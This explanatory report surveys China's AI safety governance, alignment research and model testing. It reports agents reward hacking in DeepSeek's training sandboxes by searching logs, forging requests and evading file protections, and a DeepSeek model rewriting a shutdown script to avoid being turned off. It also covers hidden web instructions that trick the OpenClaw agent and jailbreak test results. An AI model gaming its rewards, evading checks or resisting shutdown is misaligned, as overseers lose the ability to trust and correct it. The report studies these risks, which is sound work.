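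Singer and colleagues described the members of the CnAISDA group as policy entrepreneurs, people who use their position and contacts to promote an idea. International recognition helped them, because AI safety became a respectable subject in China after Chinese scientists signed statements with famous foreign colleagues and China attended the summit at Bletchley Park. However, Singer and colleagues suspected in the same study that the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a seat in global discussions.

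Geopolitechs was more sceptical, judging that many of the academic debates on AI governance "seem to have limited influence on actual policymaking". The evidence fits both views, depending on where the scholars work. Scholars outside the bureaucracy have published several drafts of a general AI law, but the government has shown no hurry to pass one. Those inside the drafting bodies have had more influence. CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory now help run the group that writes the standards, which can take effect without a new law.

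A visible incident can prompt official action faster than either group can. OpenClaw, an AI agent, spread rapidly in China in early 2026. The industry ministry's vulnerability database issued a warning on 5 February, and in mid-March the national emergency response team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could trick the agent into leaking data. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a guide to using it safely. TC260 soon had a draft practice guide covering everything from installation to removal. This took weeks, whereas concern about loss of control took years to get from scientific papers to the framework. OpenClaw was already on people's computers, so nobody had to be persuaded that its faults were real. The quick response suggests that a serious accident with an agent in China could change the rules quickly, for better or worse.

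### Political requirements in safety standards

The institutions that write about loss of control also write the rules on political content, so China Media Project's point about "core socialist values" in the AI *anquan* standards is also relevant to the framework. Sheehan and Singer took the passages on catastrophe seriously, but they considered control over politically sensitive content the main force behind China's binding AI rules and did not expect that to change.

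Version 3.0 mixes the two concerns in places. According to TC260, false or biased training data can harm a model's alignment with human values and even lead it to produce "illegal information" (违法信息). The document uses the same term when describing attacks that bypass a model's safeguards. In China, illegal information can include both bomb-making instructions and criticism of the Party. A better method for making safeguards hold would help block both, so foreign researchers who helped develop one might reduce the danger of terrorism and also strengthen censorship.

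One reply is that the two kinds of rule differ in what they protect against. CAICT's revised benchmark lists content safety and frontier safety as separate categories. In version 3.0, the passage on models that deceive evaluators or disable shutdown scripts contains nothing political, and a safety researcher in London could use it unchanged. On this view, critics are right about the content standards but wrong to dismiss everything else labelled *anquan*. Foreign partners could work on tests for deception or weapons knowledge without taking part in the questions about socialist values.

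This reply is mostly convincing for tests, because anyone who reads a test question can see whether it concerns nerve gas or the Tiananmen protests of 1989. It is less convincing for techniques, because filtering training data, making a model refuse and blocking attacks on its safeguards work in much the same way whatever the forbidden subject is. Western companies use the same techniques, so the objection applies to them too, but China's list of forbidden subjects is longer and the state decides what is on it.

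A combined score can also hide how a model handles dangerous requests. If ninety of a hundred test questions concern political content and ten are dangerous requests, a model can score 90 per cent while helping with every dangerous request. Published results need to give each category separately, and CAICT has not always tested all of them. Its published results for 2025 covered only false answers and the security of coding models, and the tests it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the risks in its new benchmark, according to AI Safety in China.

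The two kinds of rule differ most in their legal force. A company that offers a generative AI service to the Chinese public must meet requirements on political content, but the framework's advice to guard against deception and loss of control is not binding. When time or computing power is short, a sensible manager will run the compulsory tests first.

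## Alignment research done in China

Universities do most of the alignment research in China. They are not subject to the compulsory tests that occupy companies' engineers, so they can study questions that Chinese rules barely address, such as whether safety training lasts. Company teams also publish alignment research, and those that train agents have a practical reason to do so, because agents that cheat spoil the training.

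### The groups and their output

Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the safety of frontier models in the six months to May 2024, up from six a month in the previous seven months. The count covered large models and AI for scientific research, and left out many safety papers about smaller models. Much of the work came from 11 groups, each of which had to include a researcher who had guided at least three of the papers. Concordia AI judged who had guided a paper from the last two or three names in its author list.

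The 2026 edition counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). It listed 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities. Shanghai AI Laboratory co-wrote roughly one paper in ten.

April's figure is almost four times the average of two years earlier, but a single month is weak evidence of a trend because conference deadlines bunch papers together. AI research as a whole has also grown, so the counts do not show that Chinese scientists spend a larger share of their time on safety.

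Whether a paper counts as Chinese is sometimes unclear. The 2024 list included Microsoft Research Asia, which belongs to an American company, and a ByteDance team whose safety researchers worked in the United States. The table gives examples from the main institutions.

| Institution | Examples of its safety research |
|---|---|
| Peking University | Training methods that limit harm, the theory of why alignment fades, and ways to read from a model's internal activity what it represents other people as believing |
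| Tsinghua University | Tests of how well Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V withstand misleading images, and (with Ant Group) a security framework for the agent OpenClaw |
| Fudan University | Tests of models that use tools, watermarks for AI-written text, and methods that make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Benchmarks for misuse and for Chinese values such as harmony, and large reasoning models trained for safety |
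| Chinese Academy of Sciences | Proposals for how people and advanced AI could develop values together |
| Companies | Unlearning (ByteDance) and defences against agents that cheat (DeepSeek, Xiaomi) |

Zeng Yi's work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences is the furthest from engineering. In 2025 Zeng and several colleagues proposed "super co-alignment", which combines outside supervision of an advanced AI with an attempt to give it self-awareness and empathy. The proposal is more a research plan than a result, and it would be hard to distinguish empathy in a machine from a good imitation.

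### Safe RLHF

Safe RLHF is the best-known method from Peking University's alignment group, which Yang Yaodong leads. Josef Dai, Xuehai Pan and colleagues introduced it in the October 2023 paper *Safe RLHF: Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

Ordinary RLHF trains a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer. If someone asks how to get into a locked car, the more helpful answer may also be the more dangerous one, and two careful annotators can disagree because they weigh those qualities differently. Dai and colleagues asked annotators to judge separately which answer was more helpful, regardless of harm, and which was more harmful. The annotators also marked each answer as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm.

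The choices about helpfulness trained a reward model, *R*. The judgements about harm trained a cost model, *C*, by making this quantity as small as possible:

−log σ(*C*₁ − *C*₂) − log σ(*s*₁*C*₁) − log σ(*s*₂*C*₂)

Answer 1 is the more harmful of the two, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *s* is +1 for an answer marked unsafe and −1 for one marked safe. The first term trains the cost model to rank answers. The other two push the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it, so the sign of the cost indicates whether an answer is acceptable, which a ranking alone would not.

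The language model then has to earn as much reward as it can while its average cost stays within a limit:

maximise E[*R*] subject to E[*C*] + *d* ≤ 0

E is the average over prompts and the model's answers, and *d* sets how strict the limit is. To solve the problem, the team used a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which sets how heavily harm is penalised. Training repeatedly adjusts the model to increase E[*R*] − λ(E[*C*] + *d*), raising λ while the average cost is over the limit and lowering it towards zero when the cost is under.

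Suppose a dangerous answer has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, and a safer one has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. With λ at 0.2, the dangerous answer scores 1.8 and the safer one 1.2, so training favours the dangerous answer. If the model produces too many dangerous answers, λ rises. Above 0.5, the safer answer scores higher, and when λ reaches 1, it scores 2 and the dangerous answer scores 1.

The team started from a reproduction of Alpaca, Stanford's 7-billion-parameter model based on Meta's LLaMA. It ran three rounds of training, and in the later ones added prompts that testers had written to provoke bad answers. The share of harmful answers on its evaluation prompts fell from 53 per cent to about 2.5 per cent. Human judges also rated the final model more than 200 Elo points above the original on both helpfulness and harmlessness. In this rating system, which is also used in chess, a 200-point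 lead means winning about three comparisons in four. When the team fixed the penalty for harm in advance, very high or low penalties improved one quality at the expense of the other, and moderate ones still did worse than an adjustable penalty.

The experiment used a small model and single questions, not long conversations. A limit on average cost can also miss rare disasters. If 99 answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which looks safe. For misuse that could kill many people, the one answer matters more than the other 99. One of the team's 14 categories of harm covers controversial topics and politics, so the overlap between safety and censorship in Chinese standards also appears in the training data.

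### Why alignment wears off

A model can lose the behaviour it learned from such training. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi of Princeton University and colleagues showed that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo (training it further) on ten harmful examples could undo its safeguards for less than 20 cents.

*Language Models Resist Alignment*, by Jiaming Ji, Kaile Wang and colleagues, most of them from the Peking University group, tries to explain this fragility. It won a best paper award in 2025 at ACL, the leading conference on computational linguistics. The paper uses the term "elasticity" for an aligned model's tendency to return to the behaviour it learned in pre-training when someone trains it further. Pre-training is the long first phase, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. "Resist" in the title does not imply that the model has a motive.

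Their theory treats a language model as a program for compressing text. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it needs to store it, so the compression rate shows how well the model fits a body of data. Let *k* be the size of the pre-training data divided by the size of the alignment data. When a small amount of new data disturbs the model, Ji and colleagues derive

dγ₂/d*l* = Θ(−*k* · dγ₁/d*l*)

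Here γ₁ and γ₂ are the normalised compression rates for the pre-training and the alignment data (lower is better), *l* is the size of the new data relative to the alignment data, and Θ means "of the order of". The model's fit to the alignment data worsens roughly *k* times as fast as its fit to the pre-training data improves. Since pre-training data is often thousands of times larger, a small disturbance can badly damage alignment. Ji and colleagues compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

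The researchers tested this in two ways. In the first, they trained a model on alignment data, saved copies at successive stages and had each copy answer a set of prompts. They then trained early copies on the answers of later ones, which moves a model forward, and later copies on the answers of earlier ones, which moves it back. Moving a model back was consistently easier, as measured by its smaller errors during training. This held for three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and for data on helpfulness, truthfulness and safety.

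The second test measured how fast a model rebounds. Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Google's Gemma 2B on varying numbers of good examples, up to 10,000, and then on a much smaller number of bad ones. Models that had seen more good examples started with better scores, but their scores fell faster, and the fall slowed as the models approached their original behaviour. The rebound was stronger in models with more pre-training and in larger models, which the team checked using versions of Alibaba's Qwen with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

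The first test's result may also have come about because an early copy's answers are plainer and easier to predict, so that any model would learn them with smaller errors. The rebound test is better evidence because it does not have this weakness. The theory also rests on an assumption about how patterns are distributed in the data. The team lacked the resources to follow one model through its whole pre-training and alignment.

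The models were all much smaller than today's leading ones. But if the rebound keeps growing with size, anyone who downloads a large open-weight model could undo its safety training with little effort. Adding more of that training before release would improve the model's test scores without preventing this. The paper explains the weakness but does not offer a tested fix.

### SafeWork

Shanghai AI Laboratory works with larger models. Its director, Zhou Bowen, argues that safety should improve as fast as capability. The laboratory calls this the "AI-45° Law", after the diagonal on a graph of safety against capability. In July 2025 it published *SafeWork-R1*, a report on a model meant to show that this is possible.

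The team began with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an Alibaba model with 72 billion parameters that handles text and images. It first trained the model on worked examples of long reasoning. It then used reinforcement learning to train for several goals at once, with separate "verifiers" (programs that score answers) for safety, values and factual knowledge. Later stages trained the model to reason more briefly and to check its answers against outside sources. Verifiers can also steer the model's reasoning while it is producing an answer.

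SafeWork-R1 scored on average 46.5 per cent higher than the original model on safety benchmarks, with no loss of general ability. It also beat GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 on those benchmarks. The laboratory repeated the training on three other models, the smallest with 7 billion parameters, and got similar improvements.

This seems to contradict Safe RLHF, which starts from a tension between being helpful and being harmless. The two views are compatible if the goals conflict only once a model is already fairly good at both. A model that misunderstands a dangerous image can become safer and more capable by learning to interpret it correctly, and the benchmarks in the SafeWork report contain many such cases. But a full answer to a chemist's question about a toxic compound may also help a poisoner, however well the model understands the question. The report shows that safety training need not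 reduce capability, which is a weaker claim than the 45-degree law.

A model trained against verifiers may improve partly by learning what the verifiers reward. Independent tests with questions unlike those in training would help show how much of the gain is real. An average is also a poor guide to the worst answers, and Safe RLHF's limit on average cost has the same weakness.

The laboratory also uses the name SafeWork for a risk management framework it wrote with Concordia AI. It then assessed about 20 Chinese and Western models in a report of around 100 pages. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI that the report's concerns and results resembled those of Western laboratories despite China's different political system.

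### Agents that cheat in training

In reward hacking, a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the task or the scoring, as when a coding model rewrites its tests. The problem gets worse with agents, which can search files, run programs and use networks. DeepSeek published an unusually frank account of the problem in a September 2026 paper with Tsinghua researchers.

*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang et al., 2026) describes the system behind DeepSeek's agent training from version 3.2 of its model to version 4.1. DSec gives each agent a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with the files and software for one task, such as repairing a faulty program. The training system scores the result, often by running tests, and adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. One unit of about 160 machines serves about 3 million sandboxes a day. If agents cheated successfully in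 one sandbox in a thousand, there would be about 3,000 successful cheats a day.

Some agents searched the platform's own logs for leftover answers. Others tried to forge user requests, or to replace a basic system program to get around checks. After DeepSeek restricted access to files and communication channels, one agent tried to reach a protected file through an obscure low-level operation, which damaged the file system and forced it to shut down. Agents also looked outside the sandbox for existing solutions. For example, when a task was to write a new function for a software package, an agent could install a newer release that already contained it.

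Tests of the finished program cannot catch this kind of cheating, because a copied solution works as well as an original one. Huang and colleagues therefore try to remove the opportunity to copy. The agents that build tasks have different accounts from the agents that solve them, and DeepSeek wipes leftover data before it stores a task for use. Inside the sandbox, access rules protect logs and communication channels even from an agent with full administrator rights. Each sandbox also has its own list of permitted network destinations, which can change between stages of the task. For example, an agent may need to download standard software during setup but not need to go online while it writes the solution.

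Huang and colleagues distinguish cheating from accidents, which can be just as destructive. One agent searched every file on its machine and accidentally triggered a bug that crashed the operating system. Another was supposed to attack a separate practice target but attacked its own environment by mistake. They acknowledge that access rules give no general protection against accidental damage of this kind.

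DeepSeek's paper shows convincingly that agents cheat, but offers much less evidence that its defences work. It gives no figures for how often agents cheated before and after the new rules, though it reports in detail how much faster DSec runs than the alternatives. One heavy workload took about 35 minutes when sandboxes loaded files only as needed, and over an hour when they loaded everything first.

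Closing off shortcuts also doesn't show whether the model would take one elsewhere. It probably helps somewhat, since a model that is never rewarded for cheating is less likely to learn to cheat. Xiaomi went further with a later model. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that the company's engineers saw a tendency to reward hacking in early experiments, turned the cases into training examples, and added these partway through training, before reinforcement learning began. They also cleaned up the environments, deliberately looked for loopholes, and ran audits throughout training.

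A third Chinese developer focuses on how to respond after an agent tries to cheat. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes a system that blocks forbidden operations and tells the agent it has done so, which lets the agent continue the task honestly. The developer removes confirmed cheating from the training data and uses it to write new blocking rules. This stops the model from learning cheats that the auditors recognise, but any they miss stay in the data and still earn rewards, so training could come to favour the cheats that are hardest to detect.

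*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey with a contact author at Fudan University, attributes reward hacking to rewards that depend only on the final result and leave the intermediate steps unconstrained. It recommends scoring those steps too, but warns that advanced agents may hide their intentions in very long chains of reasoning, where human or automated monitors would struggle to find them. More supervision of the steps would then help only if the written reasoning reflected the agent's actual intentions.

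The OpenAI agents that broke into other companies' systems in July 2026 were trying to get a better score. The incidents in DeepSeek's paper had the same cause, though they damaged only the company's own infrastructure, and DeepSeek is not considered unusually cautious. Chinese developers therefore have a commercial reason to work on at least one part of the loss-of-control problem, whatever their government requires.

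### The traffic with Western research

All this work depends heavily on Western research. Safe RLHF and the elasticity experiments used models from Meta, and DeepSeek tested its system on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, two American benchmarks for programming and computer use. Dario Amodei, who now wants to cut Chinese laboratories off from American chips, was first author of the 2016 paper that Huang and colleagues cite for the concept of reward hacking.

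Chinese groups have also tried to improve on Western methods. Microsoft Research Asia and a Chinese partner institute worked on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's technique of training a model to follow a written set of principles. Their version selects relevant guidelines from a safety library and adds them to the user's request. Researchers at Tianjin University built a benchmark that tests for "power-seeking", "self-awareness" and willingness to cooperate with other AI systems, much the same tendencies that Anthropic tested for in 2022.

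Western researchers use Chinese methods and materials too. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle used test questions from two of the Peking University group's datasets when it built WildGuard, a program that detects harmful requests and answers. Others experiment on Chinese open-weight models. In 2025 Jan Betley and several colleagues trained models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, to write insecure code and found that some became hostile and deceptive on unrelated subjects. They called this effect "emergent misalignment", a phrase the Fudan survey used in its subtitle a year later.

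Researchers in China and abroad often write surveys and shared reference works together. Peking University researchers led *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* (2023), one of the field's standard introductions, with co-authors from Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon, the University of Southern California and Concordia AI. Its last author is Gao Wen, the adviser who told the Hong Kong forum that development is paramount. Duan Yawen of Concordia AI co-authored the *2025 AI Agent Index*, which documents the safety features of agents on the market. AI Safety in China reported that Concordia AI also organised a workshop on open-weight models with the American researchers Stephen Casper and Rishi Bommasani. Zhou Bowen, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan were on the steering committee of Casper and Mindermann's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a research agenda from Singapore.

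Company research is more closed. DeepSeek's paper has many authors, all from DeepSeek or Tsinghua. DeepSeek released the code for some of DSec's storage components, but the paper does not mention releasing the access rules. A competent foreign team could rebuild the rules from the paper's description, since they rely on standard parts of Linux.

The DSec paper also shows why Bucknall and colleagues counted shared research infrastructure among the riskier kinds of cooperation. A few of its pages deal with cheating, but most of the rest would help any reader, perhaps an American one, train more capable agents more cheaply.

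### Quality and gaps

In 2024, eight of the 11 key groups had a senior safety researcher who had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at a major machine learning conference, or who was among the most cited 2 per cent of scientists in their field. *The State of AI Safety in China* took this as a sign that the groups' future safety work would probably be good, but admitted that such measures are incomplete and lag behind. Because these honours mostly reward earlier work on other subjects, prizes for the safety papers themselves are better evidence. The elasticity paper won an ACL award, and the Center for AI Safety, an American organisation, listed a ByteDance paper on unlearning among the best of 2023, though ByteDance's US team wrote it.

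The strongest Chinese papers are good by international standards, but the typical paper may not be. Many describe a new benchmark or attack on a model, which takes a small team a few months. Fewer examine why a whole class of methods fails, as Ji and colleagues did.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, was the least represented of the main areas in 2024. Concordia AI said this was partly because much of the research used models too small to be counted. Work on larger models has appeared since. In October 2024, Fudan researchers released *Llama Scope*, a set of 256 sparse autoencoders, which break down the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B into features that people can try to interpret. The approach owes much to Anthropic. Llama 3.1 8B, with eight billion parameters, is still far smaller than frontier models. Chinese researchers have less reason than most to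 limit themselves to small models, because they can study the internals of the large ones that Chinese companies release.

Scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on tasks that people cannot judge unaided, was also at an early stage in 2024. It will matter more as models surpass their supervisors. Yang's group had tried "weak-to-strong correction", in which a small model learns to correct a larger model's answers. This works when mistakes are easier to spot than to avoid. Correcting a model that deliberately deceives its supervisors would be harder.

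These gaps may already show in the models companies release. Concordia AI concluded from its monitoring for the first quarter of 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. Chinese groups produce many benchmarks of dangerous questions, which can test for misuse, but nobody can write a similar list of questions for loss of control.

Funding also influences what people study. Nick Corvino, who writes for the newsletter ChinaTalk, said that independent safety researchers in China had "basically no money" and few full-time posts, EconoTimes reported. Chinese charities gave 14.6 billion yuan to scientific research in 2023, but no published figure shows how much, if any, went to AI safety. Foreign foundations cannot easily fill the gap, because they must either register an office in China or fund temporary projects through a Chinese partner's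 bank account. Corvino argued that the system favours established institutions. In the United States and Britain, small independent groups did much of the early research on deceptive models, often with money from a few donors. A Chinese researcher with an unfashionable worry about loss of control has to persuade a university, a state laboratory or a paying customer to support the work, and customers are more willing to pay for help with legally required tests.

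## How Chinese companies test and release their models

China's compulsory tests take place after training and before an AI service's public launch, and they deal mostly with political content. It is largely up to the developer whether anyone also checks that a new model will not write malware or resist being switched off. According to ChinAI's summary of an interview with Zhang Linghan, a professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, China does not require regular red-teaming of frontier models and relies mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

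The courts may add some pressure to test models. According to Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, an opinion from the Supreme People's Court makes the provider of a generative AI program liable for harm only if it was at fault. Under the official commentary, developers and providers owe more care, relative to users, as their systems become more autonomous. A company that had skipped tests its competitors run would presumably find it harder to show it had been careful. Voluntary testing could therefore gain some legal weight, though only in cases where harm had already occurred.

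### What companies promise and publish

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed the AI Safety Commitments, which go beyond what the law requires. The companies promised, among other things, to red-team their models, set up teams responsible for safety and be open about what their models can do. Concordia AI credits CAICT, a state-affiliated think tank, with a central role in such corporate commitments.

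The promise of openness is the easiest to check. SemiAnalysis looked for published safety results for 857 models that the nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It could match results to a specific model in 31 cases, or 3.6 per cent, and only nine of those models had results available by launch, China Economic Review reported. It found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. The companies may have run tests and kept the results private. The count also goes back to 2021, when models were much weaker and few developers anywhere published such tests, so 3.6 per cent probably understates what companies do for their best models today. But customers deciding whether to use a new Chinese model on launch day have nearly always had to decide without published safety results.

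Outside graders have given low marks for similar reasons. In the Future of Life Institute's index for summer 2026, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). DeepSeek received an F, as did the American company xAI and the French company Mistral, while Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+ (eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, 2026). A company that tests carefully but publishes nothing will do badly on such an index. The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a red line.

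Concordia AI reported that ByteDance had set up a new safety department by October 2026. Remler found that ByteDance's Doubao models were among those that had largely stopped refusing dangerous biology questions. A safety department might have caught this before the public did if it had the power to hold back a release, but might have made no difference if it could only advise the engineers.

### When a model is too dangerous to release

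Testing a model is of limited use unless the developer has decided what result would stop a release. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 to give Chinese developers a method for deciding this. An assessor first considers where people will use the model, who or what might cause harm, and which abilities would make the harm possible. Tests then cover seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, uncontrolled AI research by AI, deception, self-replication and collusion between models.

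Each area has two thresholds. Below the "yellow line", a developer can release the model and keep monitoring it. Between the yellow line and the "red line", the developer should add safeguards and limit who can use the model. Beyond the red line, the developer should suspend development or deployment. The framework has since been revised several times. AI45Lab's project page, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, sorts the dangers by the source of the threat, which is malicious outsiders in misuse and the model itself in loss of control.

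No company has to follow the framework, but DeepSeek has borrowed from it. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks, which refers to red-line categories from version 2.0 of the framework, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek will now decide separately whether to offer a model through its own service and whether to publish the weights.

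The business newspaper Yicai gave the fullest account of DeepSeek's rules for open release (刘, 2026, in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). Before publishing the weights of any model, DeepSeek will test it without the safeguards that run on the company's servers, because those are not included with the weights. It will then put the model in one of three tiers for each type of risk.

| Tier | The model's dangerous abilities | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
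|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | The applicable safety tests |
| L2 | At or above the best open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | An analysis against the red lines, strict safeguards and approval by its ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Committee approval, and a documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line |

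A model's tier depends on how it compares with its competitors. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 on a hacking test and the best closed one scores 80. A DeepSeek model that scores 65 would be in L2. If Moonshot then released an open-weight model that scored 70, the same DeepSeek model would drop to L1 and face only the ordinary tests. This makes some sense, because a criminal who could already download Moonshot's model would gain little from DeepSeek's. But if every company adopted the rule, only the one that raised the record would face the stricter review, and each new record would make it easier for the others to release their next models. The red lines are supposed to be fixed limits, but DeepSeek does not require L1 models to be compared with them.

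The policy also leaves the decision inside the company. The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy and technical teams. It invites outside experts only when it sees a need. DeepSeek keeps its record of an L3 model's safety margin internal, so outsiders will not be able to see how much margin it judged a published model to have.

### Three models and three kinds of precaution

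When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A Concordia AI researcher quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly delaying an open release on safety grounds.

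The company's own figures explain its caution. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of reasoning about software vulnerabilities, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8 per cent. On ExploitBench, where a model must understand a real flaw and show that it can exploit it, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent, more than double the score of its predecessor, GLM-5.2. Starting with GLM-5.2, Z.ai and more than ten security teams had also found 2,436 flaws in 269 real software projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity (吕, 2026, in *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全*). Z.ai began submitting the flaws to China's national vulnerability databases so that they could be fixed.

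During the two-week delay, vetted security partners tested the model. Z.ai then published the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. The delay gave defenders a head start, but two weeks is a short time to fix more than a thousand serious flaws and install the fixes on users' machines. Two of the three protections Z.ai described (screening risky requests and monitoring the model's work) run on the company's servers. Only the third, training the model to refuse malicious tasks, is included in the published weights, and a skilled user can remove it.

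On 24 October Moonshot announced that it had reduced the cyber-offensive capabilities of its new open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro (AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). Weakening the skill itself suits an open release better than training the model to refuse, because someone who removes the refusals cannot recover a skill the model lacks. But if Moonshot only trained the model to perform badly, the Peking University work on elasticity suggests that a little further training could bring the skill back. The reduction also makes the model less useful to defenders, who need much the same skill to find flaws before attackers do.

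As a precaution, DeepSeek commissioned and paid for an outside test of its model. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) appeared on 26 November, a week before the new policy. The fee was agreed in advance, and Concordia AI designed and interpreted the tests. DeepSeek could not change the findings. The evaluators had the same kind of access as an ordinary customer and could not see the model's inner workings. They compared the model with GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol and an earlier version of V4 Pro.

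V4 Pro's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open-weight model in all five areas tested, so it would probably fall in L1 under DeepSeek's policy. It could help a user find and exploit flaws but could not complete an attack on a live target by itself. It did better than human baselines on some biology tests and might help with practical laboratory problems.

The model's weak point was its resistance to jailbreaks. When the evaluators adapted their jailbreaks to its responses, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. DeepSeek's guardrails restored 18 to 47 points, depending on the type of risk, but people who run the downloaded weights do not have these guardrails. In relevant tests, the model rewrote a shutdown script to avoid being turned off in 40 per cent of cases without guardrails and 12 per cent with them.

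The true shutdown rate could be higher or lower than these figures, because Concordia AI often saw signs that the model recognised the shutdown test as a test. Such a model may behave better than it would in real use, or may act out the scenario it has been given. The model also tended to search for answers or exploit weaknesses in the test environment, much like the agents in DeepSeek's own account of its training.

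The assessment came more than three months after 13 August, the date in the model's name. It was probably too late to affect that release, but it can still influence the next one.

### How a risk index works

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitor tracks models over time. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and four dangers: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Each model gets a capability score, based on tests of what it can do, and a safety score, based on tests of what it refuses or how honestly it behaves. The risk index combines the two and is highest for models with high capability scores and low safety scores.

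A simplified index, which is not Concordia AI's own formula, shows how this works. Let *C* be capability and *S* safety, both from 0 to 100:

risk = *C* × (100 − *S*) / 100

A strong model with *C* = 80 and *S* = 90 has a risk of 8. A weaker one with *C* = 40 and *S* = 50 has a risk of 20, although it is half as capable. If both are open-weight models and someone removes all their safeguards, *S* falls to zero and the risks become 80 and 40, so the stronger model becomes the more dangerous one. Two testers could therefore agree on every measurement and still rank the models in opposite orders, because one assumes the safeguards stay in place and the other assumes they are removed.

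The index is also sensitive to small changes when safety scores are high. If the strong model's safety score drops from 90 to 80, its risk doubles.

*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which summarises the first report, says that the record high for the risk index rose over the previous year by 31 per cent for cyberattacks, 38 per cent for biology, 17 per cent for chemistry and 50 per cent for loss of control. The risk indices of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models stayed low throughout. Those of DeepSeek's, Alibaba's and MiniMax's models rose early and then fell for cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, while that of Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply for biology. On a test with 31 jailbreak methods, only 40 per cent of models scored above 80 out of 100. Open-weight models were generally about as safe as closed ones if nobody had tampered with them.

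The loss-of-control figures are the hardest to interpret. Concordia AI uses honesty scores as an early warning sign of loss of control, reasoning that a dishonest model might misrepresent its abilities or intentions. On its honesty test, 30 per cent of models scored below 50. But a model can answer honestly in a chat and still exceed its permissions as an agent.

By the first quarter of 2026, safeguards against misuse had improved, but there had been no progress on loss of control. Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform at the World AI Conference on 19 July 2026, and its August update reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold (Concordia AI). Models became much more capable in those months, above all at hacking, but part of the rise may be due to new tests or weightings in version 2.0.

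### The government testers

CAICT's most detailed results cover 15 open-source coding models: nine from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. It rated one as controllable risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and 9.5 per cent of the outputs could do real harm without changes. The models refused more advanced prompt attacks less than 40 per cent of the time, according to Concordia AI.

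These are alarming figures for a state-affiliated body to publish about Chinese companies. But CAICT anonymised most of its results, so a programmer cannot tell which two models it considered high-risk. It also reported that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model from 2025 gave harmful answers three times as often as before when testers tried to induce them. CAICT may need to offer anonymity to get companies to cooperate. It works with an industry alliance to persuade them to take part, and in 2026 it invited them to register their models for tests in June and July, with certificates afterwards (ChinAI). A company that expects public embarrassment can decline. But according to Remler's evidence, Chinese developers restored their safeguards after public tests had exposed them by name, and anonymous results do not apply that pressure.

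The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre in the Commerce Department, names the models it tests. It ran the DeepSeek jailbreak test that Anthropic cited. A more recent American and British evaluation found Kimi K3 roughly equal to American frontier models from about six months earlier, according to Lawfare, an American publication on national security law. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute presumably ran that evaluation together.

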